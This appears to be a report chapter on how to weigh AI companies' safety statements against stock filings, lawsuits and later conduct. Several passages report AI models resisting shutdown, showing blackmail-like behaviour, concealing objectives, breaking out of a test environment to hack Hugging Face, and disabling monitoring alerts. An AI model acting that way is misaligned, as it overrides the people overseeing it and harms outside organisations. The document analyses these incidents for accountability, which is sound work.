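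OpenAI's offers are vaguer. According to ABC News, its representatives told reporters in September that they had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing, though such talks don't bind anyone. The representatives also argued for independent auditors if the government wouldn't regulate.

Critics see these conditions as a way to look responsible without giving anything up, or even as a new form of capture. TechCentral.ie reports that people in the industry and the White House accuse Anthropic of using safety as a pretext to slow its rivals. But a sincere company might set the same conditions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a game in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. Suppose that two companies each value a joint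 slowdown at 3, a race at 1, racing while the other slows down at 4, and slowing down alone at 0. Both will race unless something commits them to slowing down, even though both would prefer the joint slowdown. A company in this position has good reason to refuse to pause alone and to be sincere in offering to pause if others do.

Now suppose that another company would rather race. A joint slowdown would leave it worse off by 2, but offering one brings it good publicity worth 0.1. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that its rivals will accept and the deal will take effect, its expected loss from a deal is 0.02, which is less than the publicity is worth, so it makes the offer. At a 20% chance, the expected loss is 0.4, so it keeps quiet. The break-even point is 5%. When a deal looks hopeless, sincere and insincere companies will both make the offer, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The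 offer becomes better evidence of sincerity as a deal becomes more likely.

This suggests watching whether a company makes its own offer easier to accept. Embedded evaluators help, because rivals can't trust a slowdown that nobody can verify. A precise trigger, such as a test result at which training must stop, would also help. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four schemes, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to run tests and pause if a model has dangerous abilities. A company that names the tests and the scheme it would accept gives its rivals something to agree to. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he names no result that would change his mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI will go well if everyone does their job, without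 really arguing for it.

Competition law is an obstacle to a coordinated pause, since an agreement between rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that the law might prevent such a pause. A company that wants a deal can draft one and ask the Justice Department whether it would object, or lobby Congress for an exemption. If the company only mentions the law when someone asks why nothing has happened, it may be using the law as an excuse. A rival could also test Anthropic's offer by publicly accepting its terms. Anthropic would then have to start negotiating the slowdown or give another reason for waiting.

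## Comparing public statements with stock-market filings and court documents

An executive of a private company who wrongly says on television that its AI is safe usually risks little more than embarrassment. If the company makes the same claim in a prospectus, people who bought the shares may be able to sue.

Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, included a false statement of a material fact or left out a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Investors don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, so the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated carefully.

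Anthropic sold about 1.13 billion shares to the public at $83 each. If a false statement came to light and the shares fell to $60, investors could claim up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion in total, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had other causes.

Under this law, investors who lose money can sue over a risk the company hid, but hardly anyone sues because a company listed a risk that never materialized. So lawyers add every risk they can think of, while the bankers and executives, who have shares to sell, want each one described calmly. A reassurance is therefore stronger evidence in a prospectus than in a blog post, while a warning may be weaker evidence there.

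In the earlier illustration, a company's routine reassurance raised a reader's belief in its safeguards only from 50% to 52%. In a prospectus, fear of a lawsuit might cut from 0.9 to 0.3 the probability that the company would give this reassurance if its safeguards were bad. The same reassurance would then raise the reader's belief to 77%. If the prospectus warns that the safeguards "could fail", the reader's belief that they are bad rises only from 50% to 51%, because careful lawyers would include that warning with probability 0.99 if the safeguards were bad and 0.95 if they were good.

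Section 11 protects investors, not the public, so a danger that would hurt bystanders without hurting the share price may not count as material. It also can't deter a company from hiding a risk of human extinction, because no one would survive to sue. No official vouches for the text either. Anthropic had to print on the cover of its Form S-1 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, had not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

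### What Anthropic told investors

The lawyers who drafted the S-1 had an unusual risk factor to describe. Risk factors are the things a prospectus lists that could hurt the investment. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called "we might cause the end of civilization" a doozy of a risk factor, and Semafor tried drafting one.

*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a sentence that Anthropic published on 26 October, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people develop or run it without appropriate safeguards, and that the risk is greatest if someone misuses the AI, copies it, turns it into a weapon or lets it act with great autonomy.

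Almost every part of this sentence makes it safer to sign. Anthropic reports people's concerns without endorsing them. The sentence refers to advanced AI in general, not to Claude, makes the danger depend on missing safeguards, and gives no probability or date. It would be true if Anthropic's managers thought the risk was one in four, or if they thought it was one in a million but some employees disagreed.

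In public, people at Anthropic have been much more specific. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI pursue the aims its makers intend), wrote in September that he personally thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. Fortune reported that he added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. But according to City AM, he stressed that the risk from current models was low, so his estimate wasn't about the products Anthropic was selling at the time.

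Amodei's January essay was conditional, like the S-1, so lawyers aren't responsible for all of the filing's conditions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised the essay as a warning of a "real danger" of civilization-level damage unless people intervene quickly and intelligently. Unlike the S-1, the essay presented the danger as Amodei's own view.

Anthropic was blunter with investors about past incidents. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company disclosed that AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. Four of its models also got into other organisations' real computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. One gained administrator access and reached a person's private information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that these models pursued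 goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

Another admission in the same document weakens that last reassurance. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". A search that finds no hidden goals is less conclusive if models can hide them.

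A sentence saying that models "have" done something is an admission, while one saying that they "could" do it may be a precaution included only to satisfy the lawyers. American law gives companies some reason to choose the right verb. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had told investors someone might misuse its users' data, even though it had known since 2015 that a researcher had improperly passed such data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. So when Anthropic writes that something "could" happen, this is modest evidence that, as far as the company knew in October 2026, it hadn't already happened in a serious way.

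Anthropic also described its own political views as a risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned its positions on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Some of this had already happened, since President Trump had said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company told investors it expected to keep speaking out anyway.

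Lansing also quotes a passage relevant to the charge that Anthropic lobbies for rules in order to profit from them. The company wrote that it has advocated regulation that could "slow our growth relative to competitors". This is weak evidence against the charge. A company attempting regulatory capture would expect the opposite effect, but the risk factors list only what could go wrong, so even a company that expected new rules to help it would mention that they might hurt it.

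The biggest gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it told investors may be over recursive self-improvement. In a June essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems" (quoted in 512 Pixels, *Anthropic Calls for Pausing Frontier AI Development as It Files for IPO*, 2026). Yet Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the S-1 that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement. On his reading, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

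These statements are compatible if Anthropic thinks it is stuck in a race. Anthropic also warned investors that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). But anyone who had heard only the public warnings might have thought Anthropic was studying self-improving AI mainly as a hazard, and the S-1 rules that out.

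In November, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit. A law that prevented full self-improvement might block something his company had just told investors it needed. If Anthropic lobbies hard for such a law, that would be good evidence that it means its warnings. The proposal should count for much less if the law Anthropic ends up supporting permits everything in its business plan.

### Confession, boilerplate or understatement

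Readers of the S-1 disagreed about what the warnings meant. Mills called the document "unusually candid". Lansing treated it as a confession the law had forced from the company, and suggested that Amodei could hardly have denied safety concerns in September with a draft on file confirming them. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, gave Ortutay a more ordinary explanation, that companies selling shares have to set out their risks very clearly. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

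The length of the risk-factor list doesn't help much. Risk factors take up 93 of the S-1's 335 pages by Ortutay's count, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by Musk's SpaceX. Mills gives totals of 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. But Quantinuum comes second in that comparison with 50,400 words, and it makes quantum computers, which hardly anyone regards as a threat to humanity. Meta went public in 2012, and lawyers may write longer lists now.

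Each interpretation fits some passages better than others. The admissions about cybersecurity tests look like a confession because they are specific, describe past events, and could have put buyers off. Most of the remaining pages are probably boilerplate. The sentence on existential risk is best read as an understatement, since someone who knew only that sentence would probably not guess that the chief executive put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. It isn't boilerplate in the usual sense, because by Mills's account no company in modern history had gone to such extremes, so the lawyers had no template to copy.

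The filing turned out to be a fairly easy test for Anthropic, though some people had expected a harder one. In September, the website The State of AI argued that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences, and that its officers and directors would now have to sign a document about it. The filing's careful wording carried little legal risk. It also didn't frighten buyers enough to spoil the sale, since the final price of $83 a share was above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). In Anthropic's video for investors, Amodei said that the company could help create "an age of miracles" if it did things right, and that it had to manage the risks carefully.

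### What OpenAI has filed

OpenAI has no equivalent public document yet, because its draft filing is still confidential. SEC rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, so readers should be able to see it before any shares go on sale. OpenAI's lawyers can now copy Anthropic's sentence about existential risk, so including it would reveal little about what OpenAI believes. It would be surprising, and worth investigating, if they left it out. The passages on the Hugging Face attack should be more useful, particularly if they give the number of similar incidents.

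OpenAI's non-profit parent publishes tax returns, which an officer signs under penalty of perjury. Its 2023 return described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to make money. Its 2024 return described the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, without the word "safely". Some critics saw this as an admission of changed priorities, but OpenAI's 2018 charter already used nearly the same words as the 2024 return, so OpenAI may just have reused familiar wording. The change is a reason to look more closely at OpenAI's conduct, but it is weak evidence of changed priorities by itself.

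### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's commercial company in San Francisco. He accuses them of both endangering the public and misleading it about safety, so the case may test whether a reassurance about AI can be unlawful.

OpenAI doesn't dispute the outline of what happened. On 21 July it announced an "unprecedented cyber incident", saying its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In a report on 26 August, it acknowledged that the experimental models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face thinks the agents were trying to get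 the answers to a cybersecurity test. The state says that about 700 agents took part and that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

The charge of deception depends on what OpenAI had told the public beforehand. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state attributes these assurances to the company:

- It ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight.
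- It monitored its models robustly.
- It tested them in secure environments, fortified well enough to stop them from breaking out and doing real damage.
- It used appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products.

These are the state's summaries, and OpenAI's exact words will matter a great deal. The July attack disproves a promise like "our models can't get out." It doesn't disprove a description of practice like "we test our models in isolated environments," unless the isolation was so poor that the word "isolated" was misleading.

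The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or left out safeguards while training and experimenting with its models, although it includes them in the models it releases. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies and says that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

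The state's best evidence for its charge about monitoring comes from OpenAI. According to the California Attorney General, the company says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. A company would be very unlikely to invent that, and it is hard to reconcile with constant oversight. Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

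Using a company's admissions against it gives every company a reason to admit less. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny than less open competitors face.

According to Xinhua, the state says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI didn't disclose about two-thirds of them. But the 27 could be the serious cases, and the rest could be cases where agents went slightly outside their limits. The state can't easily settle this because, it says, OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents.

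The exact scope of a company's reassurance matters. OpenAI later said that the July incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements are true if OpenAI meant only its own customers.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said the company had dealt constructively with Bonta's office, but the state accuses it of stonewalling.

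Anthropic's S-1 supports Pusateri's point about other labs, since four of Anthropic's models also got into outsiders' systems during tests. The point is a reasonable reply to the accusation that OpenAI was unusually reckless, but it does much less to answer the accusation of deception. If OpenAI knew that every lab had trouble containing its agents, it had more reason to be careful about telling the public that its own agents were under control.

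Bonta also has an interest in the case, because he is an elected politician and suing an unpopular industry can win votes. A complaint is advocacy, written before the other side has replied. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a lawyers' phrase for things it believes but doesn't claim to know first-hand. It dismisses several of OpenAI's statements as self-serving, but most statements made in lawsuits are self-serving, including those in this case.

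The two legal grounds need different evidence. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that a practice was fraudulent, the state has to prove only that it was likely to deceive the public, not that anyone intended it to. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Local governments in California used this kind of claim against former makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. The nuisance claim is about danger, so the state could win on it even if everything OpenAI said was accurate. If OpenAI loses the case, readers should check which claim it lost before concluding that it misled anyone.

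The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. But a court may instead count each misleading message as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

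The most informative documents may come later. If OpenAI has to file a formal answer, it will have to respond to the individual allegations. Lawsuits can also make private messages public. After Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, the company published a 2016 email in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote that it would make sense to become "less open" as they got closer to building AI. In its launch announcement a few weeks before that email, OpenAI had said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Emails about the testing environment could similarly show whether OpenAI's staff believed the company's assurances when it gave them, which its public statements alone can't show.

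### Laws against misleading safety claims

California also has a law aimed directly at false safety claims. Since January 2026, SB 53 has banned developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bans the largest developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

The title page of the complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. One possible reason is that SB 53 counts only very large disasters as catastrophic, so OpenAI could argue that its statements about a testing environment weren't about such disasters. It could also try to use SB 53's good-faith exemption, which has no equivalent in the older law.

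| Law | Who can sue | Must the speaker have known the claim was false? | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, Section 11 | Investors who bought shares sold under the filing | No | Investors' losses, measured from no more than the offer price |
| SEC Rule 10b-5 | The SEC and investors | Yes, or been reckless | Investors' losses, fines |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No | Usually an order to stop, with fines for breaking the order |
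| California Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, and people who lost money | No | Up to $2,500 per violation in a prosecutor's case, and repayment |
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | No, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | Up to $1 million per violation |

An SB 53 penalty is small for the companies the law targets. Anthropic's revenue over the year to September averaged about $1 million every 15 minutes. A finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk would still be expensive if it led customers to leave or investors to sue.

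Rule 10b-5 has become more relevant to Anthropic since its shares began trading in November. The rule covers any misleading statement that could affect investors' decisions, including one in an essay or a television interview. An executive's reassurance therefore carries more legal risk than before, and deserves slightly more weight. But the rule also gives companies a reason to keep quiet. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use it to sue over an omission unless the omission makes something else the company said misleading. So a company could face more legal risk for describing half of an incident than for never mentioning it.

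Regulators have mostly used these powers against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, and the penalties have been modest. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a total of $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC accused it of never testing whether its product was as good as a human lawyer. In a case closer to a safety claim, the FTC alleged that year that Evolv had overstated how well the AI-powered scanners it sold to schools detected weapons. The settlement banned the claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but it included no fine.

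Penalties can be much larger when a company misstates a specific, measurable danger to investors. In 2012 BP agreed to pay $525 million to settle SEC charges over its statements about the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. It had put the leak at 5,000 barrels a day when its own data indicated it could be far larger. An AI company that misstated how many times it had lost control of its agents would be in a similar position, at least if investors relied on the number.

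Most safety claims contain no such number, and courts rarely punish vague ones. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected investors' lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna over general statements about its integrity and its commitment to obeying the law. The judges called these "a textbook example of puffery", meaning talk too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. For the same reason, a company that claims to have some of the strongest safeguards in the industry probably faces little legal risk. Readers can apply the courts' test and give no weight to a claim that is too vague to sue over.

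Opinions also get some protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a company that wrote "we believe the risk from our models is low" could be liable if its own safety team had concluded otherwise and it didn't mention this. When an AI company states an opinion, a reader can ask what an investor would assume the company had done before stating it, and whether the company did so.

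Forecasts and promises are the hardest statements to challenge. Federal law protects many of a listed company's forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering. A broken promise generally counts as fraud only if the speaker never meant to keep it, which is very hard to prove. SB 53 goes further by letting the state penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can often withdraw a promise before breaking it.

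## Comparing promises with later conduct

Readers can check a company's promise even if no court would enforce it, as long as someone kept the original wording. AI companies write their own safety policies, judge whether they have followed them, and revise them, so a reader who looks only at the current version will usually find the company complying with it.

### How to audit a commitment

An audit starts with the promise's exact wording, its date, and any footnotes or definitions. "We will pause" is a stronger promise than "we aim to pause," and a footnote can weaken a firm promise into a statement of intent.

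The next step is to decide what would count as keeping the promise, before looking at what the company did. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety policy and said it planned, but did not quite promise, to release a revised version within three months. An auditor could have written down that day that xAI would pass the test if a revised policy was on its website by 10 May. The revised policy did not appear until August, so xAI missed its deadline.

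The reader then compares versions of the policy. Some companies post their old policies with redlines (copies with every change marked), and the Internet Archive keeps old versions of many pages whose owners don't keep them. A company's own summary of its changes isn't enough. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, its list of changes didn't mention that it no longer promised to test most fine-tuned versions of its models (versions retrained for a particular purpose). Former employee Steven Adler pointed out the omission.

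Finally, the reader judges whether the company broke or withdrew the promise, or whether the promise was too vague to break. A company has broken a promise if the promise was still in force when it fell due and the company didn't do what it had said. It has withdrawn the promise if it cancelled it before then, either openly or in an edit that only a close reader would notice. A promise is too vague to break if no conduct would clearly violate it. Withdrawing a promise is more honest than breaking it, but a company that withdraws one just before it becomes burdensome gains the same freedom as a company that breaks one.

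### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. ASL-3 would cover models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own at a low level.

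In that version, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them but could not yet follow the safety procedures required at their level. It would test a model during training each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and every three months. If a test showed warning signs before the safeguards for a more dangerous model were ready, Anthropic had to stop training. The main exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe.

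Anthropic's commitment to pause is unusually easy to audit. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission on British policy, the company called this commitment perhaps "the most notable aspect" of its own policy. It also warned from the start that it would revise the policy, with its board's approval.

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The delay broke a promise, though a minor and harmless one. The company then lengthened the interval between rounds to six months.

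Anthropic had also promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model past the point where it triggered the warning tests. It dropped this promise in March 2025. The changelog at the end of the policy recorded the change, but the summary on Anthropic's website described "minor updates" and didn't mention the dropped promise. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and no detailed ASL-4 tests.

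Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported this as a possible abandoned promise, then added that a redline linked from the website discussed the change. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had a rigorous process for making changes. The writer disclosed funding from the Omidyar Network, an investor in Anthropic, which if anything was a reason to favor the company.

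The best conclusion is that Anthropic withdrew the ASL-4 promise where few people would look. But if the model had already triggered the ASL-3 tests and training had continued before 31 March, Anthropic broke the promise before withdrawing it.

The largest revision came on 24 February 2026.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk |
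| Paying for a pause | Manage plans and finances so that a pause is possible | No equivalent promise |
| Public reporting | Share test results after release where possible | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| Safety goals | Define each level's tests before reaching the level below it | Publish a roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |

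If Anthropic is in a close race and even one relevant competitor is careless, which describes 2026 fairly well, neither condition in the first row holds and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It said its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended. It also said that the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth, and that some of the strictest security measures looked impossible for one company to achieve alone.

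Anthropic's main reason for revising its policy was a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and points out that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy.

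Critics thought this missed the point of making a promise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was "open for business".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, is more favourable. They disliked the revision at first but came to think that openly dropping a promise was better than keeping one Anthropic wouldn't follow. They note that the old policy would have given the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. They also point to a footnote, broadened in the policy's second version, that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without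 equivalent safeguards. The promise had therefore been conditional for some time, but Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and didn't correct people who believed it was.

Anthropic withdrew the pause promise openly and, going by its wording, didn't break it. No public evidence shows that it trained a model past a threshold without the required safeguards while the promise was in force. But the collective action problem already existed in 2023, when Anthropic had competitors and made the promise alone, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company. Readers should treat Anthropic's other promises about expensive future conduct as statements of its current intentions.

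Anthropic's finances support this reading. It can't cancel most of its computing contracts, and a company that wanted to be able to afford a pause would look for contracts it could cancel.

A later edit, in April 2026, strengthened the policy by giving Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. An audit that recorded only the edits that weakened the policy would be biased.

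### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

OpenAI's July 2023 promise was for a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", though people often remember it as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. If OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI didn't explain whether the team would get that amount every year or spread over the four years.

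In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Most of them were anonymous, and some may have been unhappy with the company, but Leike's public complaint makes their account more believable.

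The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI could count alignment research by other teams towards the total. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI wasn't keeping the promise in its first year. But because the promise was a percentage, outsiders can't give a final verdict unless OpenAI publishes both the amount of computing power it had in July 2023 and the amount it has since used for this research.

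### OpenAI's framework and its 2026 pause

In the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework (December 2023), OpenAI rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. It said it would release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards, and continue developing only those rated high or lower. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks under the framework. It also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and judged that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

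On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that point. The agents' attack on Hugging Face had happened a few weeks earlier.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives both events as causes. It says OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs, some work on Astra, and product development continued.

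Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what counts as "development". Stopping the largest runs while strengthening security fits the purpose of the rule, but some Astra training went ahead under the new controls. On the same day, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Readers should save the old version and check whether the new one still requires OpenAI to stop at the critical level.

The pause was also hard to follow from outside. OpenAI's announcement gave no test result or date that would end the hold on the largest run. Ten days later, OpenAI began training a model more powerful than Astra, and outsiders can't tell whether that run ended the hold or was separate from it.

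The cost of the pause is also uncertain. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Forlini quotes expert estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack, but these don't cover the pause. The clearest figure is for the new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so monitoring $100 million of computing would cost about another $20 million.

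OpenAI's pause is only moderately convincing evidence that the company takes safety seriously. After its agents escaped, even a company that cared only about profit would have wanted to repair its systems before continuing. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom calls the pause a legitimate effort, but argues that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

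Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI would put safety before speed when the two conflict. A company that would do so might have a 95% chance of pausing after such a summer, while one that wouldn't might still have a 60% chance, for the reasons above. These illustrative numbers give a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and raise the reader's estimate to 61%. The pause is some evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously, but much weaker evidence than a pause without an incident would have been.

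Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign. Her opinion counts in OpenAI's favour because she was on the board that fired Altman in 2023 and so has little reason to flatter him. Adler, who now runs a non-profit that works on AI standards, was less satisfied. He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

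Anthropic also paused training. On 14 August, according to Axios, it said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it had reported in late July. If the pause began soon after those incidents, it was already under way on 14 August. Both statements could be true, because a company can pause when its policy doesn't require it. But someone who read only the first would probably have assumed that Anthropic hadn't paused.

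Anthropic's pause shows that a company can slow down after withdrawing a promise to do so. It also reduced the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's pause, since each company fell less far behind while its main rival was slowing down too. The new monitoring may become better evidence than either pause if outsiders can confirm that it is still running, because OpenAI has to keep paying for it after public attention has moved on.

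### Studies that score companies

Several groups have tried to audit many promises at once. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies' public disclosures against a rubric based on the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

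A zero on that commitment means only that the researchers found no public evidence that the company protects its weights. A company with excellent security could still score zero, because it may have good reasons to describe little of it. The scores therefore measure both conduct and openness. Companies that are good at publishing documents also score higher, whether or not their staff follow those documents.

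At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Anyone can check whether a framework exists, but its quality is a matter of judgement. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The companies hadn't promised to meet SaferAI's criteria, so a low score doesn't show that a company broke its promise. A company could also score well and then ignore its framework.

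The broadest of these studies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, on the American scale from 4.3 (A+) to 0 (F). The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area scores.

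| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
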